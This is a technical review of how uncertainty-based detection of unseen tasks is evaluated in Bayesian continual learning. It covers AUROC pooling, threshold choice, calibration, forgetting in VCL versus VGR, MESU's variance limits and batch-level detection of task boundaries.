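*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* criticises an earlier benchmark as unrealistic for using equal numbers of seen and unseen inputs. The proportion of unseen inputs affects precision and AUPR but not AUROC or FPR95, the two detection measures the paper reports. Its own protocol also has an unusual mix. It splits CIFAR-100 into ten equal tasks and counts all later tasks as unseen, so 90% of the test images are unseen after the first task and 10% after the ninth. Random scores would give an AUPR-out of about 0.9 at the start and 0.1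 at the end, so AUPR can fall over such a sequence even if the detector hasn't got worse.

The right proportion of unseen images depends on the use. A classifier meant to reject unfamiliar images may receive very few of them. When a training stream switches abruptly to a new task, nearly all the incoming images are unseen.

### Single images, whole tasks and pooled checkpoints

Averaging scores over many images makes detection easier. The four seen images in the example average 0.30 and the four unseen ones 0.59. A detector that compares only these averages ranks them correctly, which gives an AUROC of 1, compared with 0.81 for single images. Averages are appropriate for detecting a task switch but are a poor measure of whether the system could reject one unfamiliar image.

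Farquhar and Gal conclude that VGR, with an AUROC of 1 against 0.76 for VCL, could in principle recognise every task it had not seen. This conclusion is about whole tasks and does not imply that every image from an unseen task would score higher than every image from a seen one. If each cell of the five-task table counts as one data point, the AUROC rests on only 150 pairs of one seen and one unseen cell, and moving one unseen cell from the highest rank to the lowest would reduce it by 0.1.

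The next choice is whether to calculate the AUROC at each checkpoint and average the results, or to pool the scores from all checkpoints first. If a seen and an unseen task score 0.002 and 0.004 at one checkpoint, and 0.2 and 0.4 at another, the AUROC is 1 at both checkpoints and so is the average. Pooling also compares the unseen score of 0.004 with the seen score of 0.2. Because the unseen score is lower, the AUROC falls to 3/4. Dividing the scores by the largest at each checkpoint before pooling brings it back to 1. Farquhar and Gal don't specify whether they drew their ROC curves before or after this division.

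Averaging is a fair way to evaluate a system that can set a new threshold after every task. If the threshold has to stay the same, pooling the raw scores is more informative.

Pooling several seen tasks within one checkpoint causes no such problem for AUROC. If the tasks have equally many test images and each is compared with the same unseen images, the pooled AUROC equals the average of the tasks' separate AUROCs. But pooling can hide an uneven distribution of errors. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of the images from five equally large seen tasks, it might be flagging 5% from each task, or 25% from the oldest task and none from the others.

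### Future tasks or foreign datasets as unseen data

The unseen images can come from later tasks in the same sequence or from an unrelated dataset. Images from later tasks are closer to what a continual learner will meet, and are usually harder to detect. In *Continual Novelty Detection*, Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021) point out that a detector can exploit differences between two datasets without recognising that the objects are new. One of their test sequences therefore divides the classes of a single dataset, TinyImageNet, into ten stages.

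Foreign datasets also have the advantage of staying the same at every checkpoint. Later tasks become seen one by one, so the unseen data they provide differs between checkpoints. A fall in AUROC could then mean that the detector has deteriorated or that the remaining tasks are harder to tell from the seen ones. A foreign dataset can still be used for testing after the final task, when no later tasks remain.

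The choice of seen and unseen images matters in such a test. In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 200 Permuted MNIST tasks, then measured how well uncertainty separated MNIST images from Fashion-MNIST images of clothing. The seen images came only from the last of the 200 tasks. Their method, MESU, deliberately forgets old tasks to make room for new ones, so false alarms are most likely on the older tasks that this test leaves out. The unseen images also differ from digits in more than their class.

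*Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) extends the sequence to 1,000 tasks and again uses Fashion-MNIST as the unseen data. Its Bayesian method reached an AUROC of 0.99, and MESU reached 0.95. Ordinary gradient descent, which has no Bayesian uncertainty, still reached 0.87, so the seen and unseen data are probably fairly easy to tell apart.

An average over unseen classes can hide failures too. *PRISM-AMC* (2026) trains a network to recognise modulation types, the different ways a radio signal can carry information. It leaves out one type at a time and tests whether mutual information detects it. The sampled networks come from Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at test time. Detection depended strongly on the type left out, and for some types the average uncertainty was not clearly separate from that of the known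 types.

### Setting a threshold without unseen data

AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but a working system does, and the threshold must be set before the inputs it should detect arrive. A simple rule is to set it at the score that 95% of seen images fall below. This fixes the false positive rate at 5% but leaves the miss rate unknown.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested this with ODIN, a detector for ordinary networks, after training on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4.3% of images from TinyImageNet but 50.9% of those from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. With a threshold chosen using the SVHN images, it would have missed 18.5% of them and wrongly flagged 18.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Benchmarks often choose a separate threshold for each unseen dataset, which is impossible in practice. The researchers recommend using one threshold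 for all datasets, set either on the seen data or on a separate set of unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the separate set, ODIN missed 17.0% of SVHN images but wrongly flagged 19.6% of CIFAR-10 images, up from 5%.

A continual learner can collect images from unseen tasks because every new task is unseen until training on it begins. Before learning task 3, it could record its scores on that task's images and use them to set a threshold for detecting task 4. This works only if task 4 is about as unfamiliar as task 3 was and learning task 3 doesn't shift the general level of the scores.

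That second condition often fails. In *TOOD*, ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026) tracked a score that is higher for familiar images as a network without Bayesian uncertainty learned five CIFAR-10 tasks. The average score for the first task fell from about 18 after the network learned it to about 6 at the end, while unseen images scored between 6 and 8. A threshold of 12 would work at the start but would reject most images from the first task by the end. The system would need to set a new threshold after every task, which requires at least a few stored examples of each.

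Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a measure that rewards detectors whose exact threshold matters less. The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) requires scores between 0 and 1. It plots the false positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves, so lower values are better. The first area is simply the average seen score, and the second is one minus the average unseen score. The measure therefore reduces to

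$$\text{AUTC}=\frac{1+\bar s-\bar u}{2}$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar u$ are the two averages. In other words, it is the raw difference from the checkpoint table on another scale. Scores of 0.002 and 0.004 give an AUTC of 0.499, barely better than the 0.5 of a random detector, and scores of 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.4, although the AUROC is 1 in both cases.

The disadvantage of AUTC is that it changes with any rescaling of the scores and does not directly measure how much the scores for seen and unseen tasks overlap. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues advise reporting it with the error rates at a fixed threshold. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which concerns arc welding, describes AUTC alongside AUROC and FPR95 and notes that the choice of threshold is critical in real applications.

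### Ranking is not calibration

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match the probability that an image comes from an unseen task, so that 70% of the images scoring 0.7 come from unseen tasks. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all eight scores in the example turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25 but leaves the AUROC at 13/16, even though the original and squared scores cannot both be calibrated. A detector that gives every image a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set but has an AUROC of 0.5.

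Farquhar and Gal describe VGR's high uncertainty on unseen tasks and low uncertainty on seen ones as good calibration. Their plot shows that uncertainty separates unseen tasks from seen ones well, which is different from calibration. Dividing mutual information by the largest value at a checkpoint doesn't turn it into a probability.

Even calibrated scores depend on how common unseen inputs are. A score of 0.9 that is correct when half of all inputs are unseen corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. When only 1% are unseen, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Calibrating the class probabilities does not help either, because a network can be right on 80% of the seen images for which it reports 80% confidence and still be just as confident about images from a task it has never seen.

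### How work from 2025 and 2026 follows detection over a sequence

Aljundi and colleagues had already adapted the evaluation to account for forgetting in 2021. After each stage, they divided the test images into three groups: images from seen tasks that the network classified correctly, images it had once classified correctly but now got wrong, and images from tasks still to come. They reported separate AUROCs for the latest stage and for earlier ones, as well as a combined figure. Leaving misclassified images out of the seen group probably makes detection look easier than it is in practice, where nobody knows which predictions are wrong. But the grouping distinguishes confusing new images with familiar ones from confusing them with forgotten ones.

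The newer protocols differ mainly in their unseen data and in how they combine checkpoints:

| Work | Seen images | Unseen images | Summary over the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnet and colleagues | Last task only | Foreign dataset | None for the Permuted MNIST comparison; one test at the end |
| *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* | All tasks so far | All later tasks | Average over tasks |
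| Udayangani and colleagues | All tasks so far | The next task | End of the sequence, and average over the sequence |
| ElAraby and colleagues | Each seen task separately | Several foreign datasets | Average over checkpoints, and decline per task |

Udayangani and colleagues test detection just before each new task, which gives $N-1$ tests for $N$ tasks. They report both the final AUROC and FPR95 and their averages over the sequence, because an average can hide a late decline. For example, with an ordinary output layer on photographs of birds, the average AUROC was 82.4% and the final AUROC was 78.8%. They also calculate FPR95 separately for each seen task, which shows whether the errors are concentrated on the oldest tasks.

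ElAraby and colleagues measure the decline directly. Let $A_{t,i}$ be the AUROC after task $t$ for separating images of seen task $i$ from the foreign datasets. For a sequence of $T$ tasks, they define the forgetting of task $i$, and an average AUROC over all checkpoints, as

$$D_i=A_{i,i}-A_{T,i},\qquad \text{average AUROC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}A_{t,i}$$

If the AUROC for a task is 0.95 just after the network learns it and 0.70 at the end, the forgetting is 0.25. Both AUROC and forgetting are needed, since a detector whose AUROC stays at 0.55 throughout shows no forgetting but was never useful.

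The average also gives early tasks far more weight than late ones, because the first task counts at every checkpoint and is the only task counted at the first checkpoint. In a sequence of five tasks, the first accounts for 46% of the average and the last for 4%. A method that protects its first task especially well could therefore score better than one that protects all five equally. Reporting the individual $A_{t,i}$ values by checkpoint and task, as Farquhar and Gal did for uncertainty, would avoid this problem.

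## False alarms on forgotten tasks and misses on similar ones

A detector that treats high uncertainty as the sign of a new task raises a false alarm when the network has become uncertain about a task it learned earlier, often because of forgetting. It misses a new task when the network is confident about images of a kind it was not trained on, often because the new task resembles an earlier one.

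### How VCL and VGR carry old tasks forward

When VCL learns task $t$, it maximises

$$\mathcal{L}^{t}_{\text{VCL}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N_t}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\big[\ln p(y_t^{(n)}\mid x_t^{(n)},\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1})$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on the $N_t$ examples of the current task. The second penalises distance from the previous approximate posterior $q_{t-1}$ and is the only part of the objective that protects the old tasks. Nguyen and colleagues give every weight an independent Gaussian, so moving a weight's mean by $\delta$ adds $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ to the penalty, where $\sigma$ is the weight's standard deviation after the previous task. A shift of 0.1 adds 50 nats if $\sigma$ is 0.01, but only 0.005 nats if $\sigma$ is 1.

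Farquhar and Gal (2019), in *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, introduced VGR as a counterpart that does not depend on the previous posterior:

$$\mathcal{L}^{t}_{\text{VGR}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N_t}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\big[\ln p(y_t^{(n)}\mid x_t^{(n)},\theta)\big]+\sum_{i<t}\;\sum_{(\hat x,\hat y)\sim G_i}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\big[\ln p(\hat y\mid\hat x,\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p)$$

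$G_i$ is a generator for task $i$, a separate network that produces labeled imitation images. After each task, VGR trains and stores a generator for that task's images. Before the next task, it draws 6,000 images per old digit from the stored generators and mixes them with the new data. It then trains the classifier on the mixture, starting from the previous weights but measuring the penalty from the original prior $p$. The likelihood therefore still includes the old tasks, so the classifier has to keep fitting them.

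On Split MNIST with one shared head of ten outputs, Farquhar and Gal found that VCL forgot every pair of digits except the latest, while VGR reached an average accuracy of 96%. VCL had reached 97.0% when Nguyen and colleagues tested it with a separate head for each task.

VGR needs more computation. Training took about 18 minutes for the classifier and 34 minutes for the generators, compared with about 7 minutes for a version of VCL that stores a few old examples. A shorter VGR run took 10 minutes in total and reached 90%. The generators also need storage that grows with the number of tasks, and they must produce good imitations, which is harder for photographs than for digits.

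Storing 40 real images per task also improved VCL, but carrying the posterior forward contributed nothing to the improvement. A version that used the same stored images but restarted from the original prior for each task was just as accurate.

### Why independent weights lose old tasks

The loss comes from approximating the posterior with independent bell curves, one for each weight. In an exact posterior, weights can be individually uncertain but tightly linked, and the approximation cannot represent those links.

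Suppose a model's prediction on task 1 is the sum of two weights, and the data put this sum at 2, with a noise variance of 0.01. Each weight has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. The exact posterior fixes the sum to within about 0.1 but lets each weight vary by about 0.7, as long as the other compensates. The closest pair of independent bell curves centers both weights near 1 and gives each a standard deviation of only 0.1, as if the data had determined them separately.

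Task 2 then requires the first weight to be 0, with the same noise. Under exact inference, the first weight moves to 0.02 and the second rises to 1.96, so the sum is still 1.98. Under the independent approximation, the first weight moves only halfway, to 0.50, and the second stays near 1. The prediction for task 1 is then 1.5 instead of 2, and the prediction for task 2 is also wrong by 0.5.

A stronger penalty cannot restore the missing link. Multiplying the penalty by ten in this example keeps the first weight at 0.91, which reduces the error on task 1 to 0.1 but raises the error on task 2 to 0.9. Farquhar and Gal multiplied VCL's penalty by 10, 100 and 1,000 on Split MNIST, and none of these changes significantly improved the results.

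In the example, the approximate posterior gives the task 1 prediction a standard deviation of 0.12, about a quarter of the actual error. Forgetting has made the model wrong without making it uncertain. In a classifier, however, the same kind of drift can raise uncertainty, because the softmax responds most strongly to changes near the boundary between two classes. Suppose the difference between two logits has a standard deviation of 1 across the sampled networks. The mutual information then depends on the average difference:

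| Average logit difference | Prediction for an old image | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Confidently correct | 0.005 nats |
| 0 | Undecided | 0.094 nats |
| −5 | Confidently wrong | 0.005 nats |

As the network forgets, its predictions for the old image shift from the top row of the table to the bottom. In the middle row, the image's mutual information is about 18 times as high as before, which causes a false alarm. In the last row, the alarm stops, but the network now misclassifies the image. A low false alarm rate on old tasks is therefore reassuring only if accuracy on them is still high.

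### Mutual information on five MNIST tasks

Farquhar and Gal compared the mutual information of VCL and VGR on all five Split MNIST tasks after training on each one, scaling the values so that the highest at each checkpoint was 1. With VGR, uncertainty was low on every learned task and high on every unseen task. With VCL, it was also high on unseen tasks, but it rose again on tasks learned much earlier. After four tasks, VCL's uncertainty on task 2 (the digits 2 and 3), which it had learned, was nearly as high as on task 5 (8 and 9), which it had not. A threshold low enough to flag task 5 would also flag much of task 2.

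The AUROC was 1 for VGR and 0.76 for VCL. Farquhar and Gal do not state whether each point on the ROC curve represents a single image or a whole task at one checkpoint. A whole task is much more likely, because they write about detecting tasks and because an AUROC of 1 for single images would mean that even badly written digits from seen tasks almost never scored higher than images from unseen ones. That is hard to believe of a network that misclassifies about 4% of digits.

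With 15 averages for seen tasks and 10 for unseen tasks, an AUROC of 0.76 means that 114 of the 150 seen-unseen pairs were in the right order. The standard error would be about 0.10 if the 25 averages were independent, but they come from the same few networks and the same five tasks, so the true uncertainty may well be larger. VGR's perfect ranking is stronger evidence, because a random ordering of 25 averages would separate seen from unseen tasks perfectly only once in 3.3 million cases.

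Farquhar and Gal must have computed VGR's AUROC from the raw scores or left out the last of the five checkpoints. At that checkpoint, every task has been seen and one has a scaled score of 1, which no unseen task can exceed, so including its scaled scores would limit the AUROC to 0.97. Leaving the checkpoint out would reduce the comparison to 100 pairs.

The experiment is good evidence that VGR ranks whole tasks better than VCL does. It gives only a rough idea of how much better, and no error rate for single images. The 2019 paper's claim that VCL's uncertainty does not distinguish seen from unseen data after the first task is too strong, since an AUROC of 0.76 is well above chance.

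The first checkpoint cannot explain the difference between the methods. Both maximise the same objective on task 1, because there are no old data to replay and no earlier posterior.

VCL also became less certain about old tasks on data other than MNIST. In *Knowing when we do not know*, Servia-Rodriguez, Mascolo and Kwon (2021) trained a variant of VCL on four audio tasks: identifying speakers, recognising background sounds, detecting stress and recognising emotions. As they added tasks, the network became less certain about those it had already learned, and the gap in uncertainty between correctly and incorrectly classified recordings narrowed. They had reduced the weight of VCL's penalty to a tenth, which helps the network learn new tasks but makes it more likely to forget old ones, so uncertainty might have risen less with the full penalty. In a separate experiment with motion-sensor data,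 accuracy on the first of two tasks fell by 9.3 percentage points with the reduced penalty and by 0.7 points with the full one. They did not measure uncertainty on tasks the network had yet to learn.

### Keeping old tasks by freezing weights

A model can also keep its uncertainty low on old tasks without replaying old data. Mehta and colleagues build each task's weight matrices from a shared dictionary of simple components. Their method learns the probability that each component is active in a task, and after training it freezes the components whose probability exceeds 0.5. New tasks can reuse the frozen components but can't change them. The distribution covers only which components are active, and the components themselves are point estimates.

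They measured predictive entropy on Split MNIST in two settings. In the first, they loaded the parameters for one task and tested the network on images from all five tasks. Entropy was much lower on the task that matched the parameters than on the other four. However, this compares matching tasks with mismatched ones, and a mismatched task is not necessarily unseen. For example, the digits 0 and 1 can have high entropy under the parameters for 8 and 9 even though the network has learned all four digits.

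In the second setting, the network did not receive the task's identity. It estimated the probability that an image came from each learned task, then averaged the tasks' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. After training on each task, entropy was low on all the tasks learned so far and higher on the rest, as it was with VGR but not with VCL.

Part of the entropy comes from uncertainty about the task. If an image seems equally likely to belong to two tasks, and the network is certain of a different digit under each, the averaged prediction is 50/50 and has an entropy of 0.693 nats, even if all the sampled weights agree. The task probabilities come from a separate model that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each task's internal features, so the entropy depends on that model as well as on the Bayesian part of the network. After the first task there is only one set of parameters to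 choose from, so task uncertainty adds no entropy, but unseen tasks already had higher entropy then. Mehta and colleagues plot these results but report no AUROC, and they leave a proper test of out-of-distribution detection to future work.

### Better approximations still forget

If approximating the posterior with independent bell curves causes the forgetting, a more flexible approximation should reduce it. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. The method is too slow for large networks, so they used a network with ten units per hidden layer and five toy tasks that each involved separating circles from squares on a plane.

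Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a set of sampled weights, but sampling for the next task requires a prior with a formula. Kessler and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of several bell curves to the samples and used it as the next prior. The mixture could have several peaks, unlike VCL's posterior. Networks drawn from the mixture performed as well on the current task as the original samples did.

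The network still forgot earlier tasks when it learned the five tasks in sequence. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did little better than single-headed VCL in this setting, and clearly worse than VCL with a separate head per task. It reached 100% accuracy when trained on all five tasks together, so a suitable posterior existed and the network was large enough. Kessler and colleagues blame the fitted mixture, which gave almost no probability to some weight settings that later tasks needed. Those settings were compatible with the old task but rare among the samples. A density that describes the current task well can therefore be a poor prior for the next one.

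The experiment measured accuracy, not uncertainty, so it does not show whether the forgotten tasks would have caused false alarms or confident errors. It also does not contradict the theory that exact sequential inference forgets nothing, because the fitted mixture was an approximation.

Melo, Abate and Gal (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, take a different approach and spread the penalty over several earlier posteriors. With two of them, the objective becomes

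$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\Big[\ln p(D_t\mid\theta)+\tfrac12\ln p(D_{t-1}\mid\theta)\Big]-\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1})-\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-2})$$

An error in the latest posterior then affects only half the penalty. The objective also includes the previous task's likelihood, which the method estimates from a limited store of old examples, so the method combines the prior-focused and likelihood-focused approaches.

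On a version of Permuted MNIST with little stored data, VCL's average accuracy fell from 95% after two tasks to 78% after ten, while the best version of the new method fell from 97% to 89%. The difference was larger on the oldest task, where VCL with and without stored examples ended at 50 to 60% and the new methods at 80 to 85%. These comparisons also measure accuracy rather than uncertainty. Less forgetting should mean fewer false alarms, but these results don't confirm it.

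### When uncertainty disappears after many tasks

When a Bayesian learner retains too much, the detector misses unfamiliar images instead of raising false alarms. Every batch of data narrows the distributions over the weights, and after enough batches the sampled networks are almost identical, so they agree on unfamiliar images too.

Bonnet and colleagues designed MESU to prevent this by limiting the posterior to roughly the last $N$ batches. Each update changes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every weight:

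$$\Delta\mu=-\sigma^2\frac{\partial C}{\partial\mu}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N\sigma_0^2}(\mu_0-\mu),\qquad \Delta\sigma=-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial C}{\partial\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{2N\sigma_0^2}(\sigma_0^2-\sigma^2)$$

Here $C$ is the prediction loss on the current batch, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior. The first part of each formula adjusts the weight to fit the batch, with larger steps for uncertain weights. The second part moves the weight slightly back towards the prior, which frees capacity for new tasks.

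Let $h$ be the curvature of the loss for one weight, a measure of how much the predictions depend on it. Without the pull towards the prior, the weight's variance shrinks towards zero, roughly as $1/(ht)$ after $t$ batches. With it, the variance settles at

$$\sigma^2\approx\frac{1}{Nh+1/\sigma_0^2}$$

If $h$ and $\sigma_0$ are both 1 and $N$ is 10,000, the variance stays near 0.0001 no matter how long training continues. Without forgetting, it would be a hundred times smaller after a million batches.

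Bonnet and colleagues compared MESU with five other methods on 200 Permuted MNIST tasks, using a network with 50 hidden units. FOO-VB Diagonal is a Bayesian method that behaves like MESU without the forgetting term. The other four do not maintain a distribution over the weights, so the researchers used the uncertainty of their single prediction instead. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate the last permutation from Fashion-MNIST clothing:

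| Method | Accuracy on the last five tasks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MESU | 91.4% | 0.95 |
| FOO-VB Diagonal | 68.7% | 0.61 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, with task boundaries | 88.5% | 0.86 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, without task boundaries | 65.7% | 0.90 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 87.0% | 0.87 |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 55.4% | 0.86 |

The Bayesian method without forgetting did far worse than ordinary gradient descent. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to its collapsed weight variances. Its poor accuracy may also have contributed, because a network that has barely learned the last permutation would probably be uncertain about it. In that case, some of the errors were false alarms on seen images.

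A second experiment separates these explanations better, because it has no task switches. The researchers trained the networks on ordinary MNIST for 1,000 passes. FOO-VB's weight variances collapsed and it gradually lost the ability to detect unfamiliar images, while MESU's AUROC stayed close to 1. The text describes the unfamiliar images as pixel-shuffled digits and the figure caption calls them Fashion-MNIST, but neither kind looks much like ordinary digits.

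The remaining experiment used photographs of five animal families, such as cats and bears, with a new species from each family in every task. MESU's uncertainty separated these photographs from pictures of whales, which belong to none of the families. The researchers did not report uncertainty on the species in later tasks, although those were the real unseen tasks. After three tasks, the network already assigned 74% of the fourth task's images to the right family. If it was also confident about those images, its confidence was justified, and flagging them as new would have done little to help classification.

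The high AUROCs of MESU and the related method tested on 1,000 tasks therefore show that their uncertainty persists through long training, but not that it can detect a new task that resembles an old one.

### Confident mistakes on similar tasks

A classifier divides all its probability among its existing classes, and training favours confident predictions. Suppose a network has trained only on the digits 0 to 4 and then receives a 7. The long diagonal stroke may activate features that the network uses to recognise a 1. Training has not linked those features to anything else, so the network confidently predicts a 1. If most of the sampled networks have learned similar features, they make the same mistake, and both entropy and mutual information stay low.

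This effect can be strong. In Farquhar and Gal's results, average entropy early in training on a second task was 0.453 nats for pixel-shuffled digits, but only 0.003 nats when the network went from digits 0–4 to digits 5–9.

The new digits' average entropy of 0.003 corresponds to a probability of about 99.97% for a single class. The shuffled digits' entropy of 0.453 corresponds to a split of roughly 83/17 between two classes, which is still far from the ten-class maximum of 2.303. Because entropy can't be negative, an average of 0.003 means that at most 1% of the new digits can have an entropy of 0.3 or more. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore miss at least 99% of them.

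The comparison is weakened because training on the second task had already begun. The labels also changed in different ways, since the shuffled task reused the ten familiar classes while the split task introduced five new ones. Shuffling the pixels of the digits 5 to 9 before training on them would have isolated the effect of resemblance. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of the 150-fold difference.

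An average predictive entropy of 0.003 nats on an unseen task is compatible with VGR's perfect AUROC on the same digits, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so it averages at most 0.003 nats on that task. Tasks can still be ranked perfectly if the averages for seen tasks are lower. With scores this small, though, single images from seen and unseen tasks could overlap heavily, since one ambiguous digit from a seen task can have a hundred times the average score of an unseen task.

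Besides making detection look easier, Permuted MNIST reduces forgetting, according to Farquhar and Gal. When the network trains on a new image, the push on the output for class $k$ is

$$p_k-y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Confident false predictions produce the largest values. They make the likelihood term of the VCL objective dominate early in training, so the penalty that protects old tasks has little influence. With shuffled images, the network is less confident and the penalty has more effect. Farquhar and Gal measured the gradients in the last layer and found that the likelihood term was indeed much larger, relative to the penalty, for split digits than for shuffled ones.

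The formula explains only part of this difference. The pushes on the outputs sum, in absolute value, to $2(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. This is 2.0 for a fully confident wrong prediction and 1.8 for an even guess among ten classes, only 10% less. The labels probably matter too. In the split task, every image pushes the old outputs down and one of the five new outputs up, so the pushes add up over a batch. In the shuffled task, the same output is correct for some images and wrong for others, so many of the pushes cancel.

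A new task that resembles an old one is harder to detect and more likely to damage what the network has learned. Permuted MNIST doesn't test for either problem, because each task shuffles the pixels in a different random order, which makes its inputs unlike those of earlier tasks.

### Old inputs with new labels

In the extreme case, the new task has the same inputs as the old one and only the labels change. Suppose a network with two outputs learns to sort digits into even and odd, and in the next task the same outputs stand for "below 5" and "5 or more". The images come from the same distribution in both tasks, so no score that depends only on the image can separate them. A random image from the new task is as likely to score higher than one from the old task as to score lower, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. This applies to every Bayesian score, even with exact inference, and to detectors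 that don't use uncertainty.

Partial overlap sets a less severe limit. If a share $r$ of the new task's images comes from the same distribution as the old task's images, the best possible AUROC is $1-r/2$. With an overlap of 60%, even a detector that separated all the remaining images from the old ones would reach only 0.70.

Kessler and colleagues analyse an example in which inference is exact and the correct answer changes while the input stays the same. The model estimates a single number $\theta$ from noisy observations, which scatter around −1 in the first task and around +1 in the second. After 110 observations from each task, the estimate is close to 0, which is wrong for both. After 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, it is near 0.82. The model wrongly assumes that one value of $\theta$ explains all the data, and exact inference can't correct that assumption.

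The uncertainty in this example gives no sign of the switch. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $v_t$ is the variance of the estimate after $t$ observations, then

$$\frac{1}{v_t}=\frac{1}{v_{t-1}}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

This formula depends on the number of observations, not their values. With a weak prior, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from $0.095\sigma$ after 110 observations to $0.067\sigma$ after 220, just as it would have if the task had never changed.

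Labels make it possible to detect the change by measuring the surprise $-\ln\bar p(y)$, where $\bar p(y)$ is the averaged probability that the network gave to the observed label. Suppose the even–odd network gives the correct class of every digit a probability of 99%. The surprise is then 0.01 nats for each image of the old task. In the new task, the labels of the digits 1, 3, 6 and 8 differ from the classes the network predicts, so each image of these digits has a surprise of 4.61 nats. The other six digits keep their old labels, so their surprise stays at 0.01 nats. If all ten digits are equally common, the average surprise rises from 0.01 to 1.85 nats.

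A few labelled images are enough to detect this. One contradiction could be a labelling mistake, and even under random labels a single image has a 60% chance of showing no contradiction. But if four of ten labels contradict the network, that result is about 100,000 times more likely under random labels than under the old task. The network's predictive uncertainty on the same ten images would not change.

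This check requires labels, so it can help during training but can't reject an input at test time. It also depends on the network retaining the old task. If forgetting has reduced its predictions to 50/50, every label has a surprise of 0.693 nats, so the check can't distinguish old labels from new ones.

If the network then learns both tasks equally well without the task identity as input, its best prediction for a 1, 3, 6 or 8 is 50/50. With enough data, all the sampled networks make this prediction. Entropy then stays at 0.693 nats for these digits while mutual information falls towards zero, so the conflict between the tasks looks like ordinary ambiguity in the images.

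## Detecting task boundaries during training

A detector can look for unmarked task boundaries by comparing the network's predictive uncertainty on each incoming batch with its uncertainty on recent batches. It has to measure the uncertainty before the network trains on the batch, because training lowers it.

A batch is much easier to identify as seen or unseen than a single image, as long as all its images come from the same task. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the noise by $\sqrt n$ but leaves the difference in mean score between tasks unchanged. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, and unseen images score half a standard deviation higher than seen ones on average. The AUROC is then 0.64 for single images, 0.98 for averages over 32 images and 0.9998 for averages over 100.

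### A running average of mutual information

Farquhar and Gal trained VGR on Fashion-MNIST, split into tasks, and recorded the mutual information of the network's predictions on each training batch. It spiked at the start of every new task. They give no formula for the running average in their detection rule, but a common choice is

$$m_t=(1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}+\alpha\,u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the average mutual information of batch $t$ and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the running average follows it. The detector raises an alarm if $u_t-m_{t-1}$ exceeds a threshold.

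They expect any sensible threshold to work, but they support this with a plot and give no detection rates. The conditions were also favourable, because each score probably averaged over thousands of images. VGR's batches held up to 30,000 images in the digit version of the experiment, and the clothing version used mostly the same settings. The rule checks for a new task only once per pass through the data, so on a stream that shows every example once, the detector would have to check every batch instead.

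VGR must train a generator on the old task's data, but those data have stopped arriving by the time the detector flags a switch. Farquhar and Gal suggest storing the data from the previous pass or training the generator alongside the classifier. Both options require extra memory and computation.

### A Gaussian process test

Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes*, instead measure how far the network's predictions have moved from the prior. An ordinary network with weights $\theta$ turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x;\theta)$. Only the last layer is Bayesian:

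$$f(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x;\theta),\qquad w\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_w^2 I)$$

This makes $f$ a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. Before training on the task, the output for an image has mean 0 and variance $k=\sigma_w^2\,\phi^{\top}\phi$. Training replaces the prior on $w$ with an approximate posterior $\mathcal N(\mu_w,\Sigma_w)$, so the output has mean $\mu=\mu_w^{\top}\phi$ and variance $\sigma^2=\phi^{\top}\Sigma_w\phi$.

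Near the training data, the posterior is narrower than the prior, and its mean has usually moved away from zero. Far from the data, it returns to the prior. Titsias and colleagues measure the distance between the two with the symmetrised KL divergence, which averages the KL divergences in both directions. For two bell curves it is

$$\ell=\frac14\left[\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{k}+\frac{k+\mu^2}{\sigma^2}-2\right]$$

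A small $\ell$ indicates an unfamiliar image, whereas a small entropy or mutual information indicates a familiar one. In these examples, the prior is $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the second number in each posterior is its variance:

| Posterior for the image | $\ell$ | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal N(1,\,0.1)$ | 4.8 | Familiar image with a clear class |
| $\mathcal N(0,\,0.1)$ | 2.0 | Familiar image halfway between two classes |
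| $\mathcal N(0.1,\,0.9)$ | 0.008 | Unfamiliar image |

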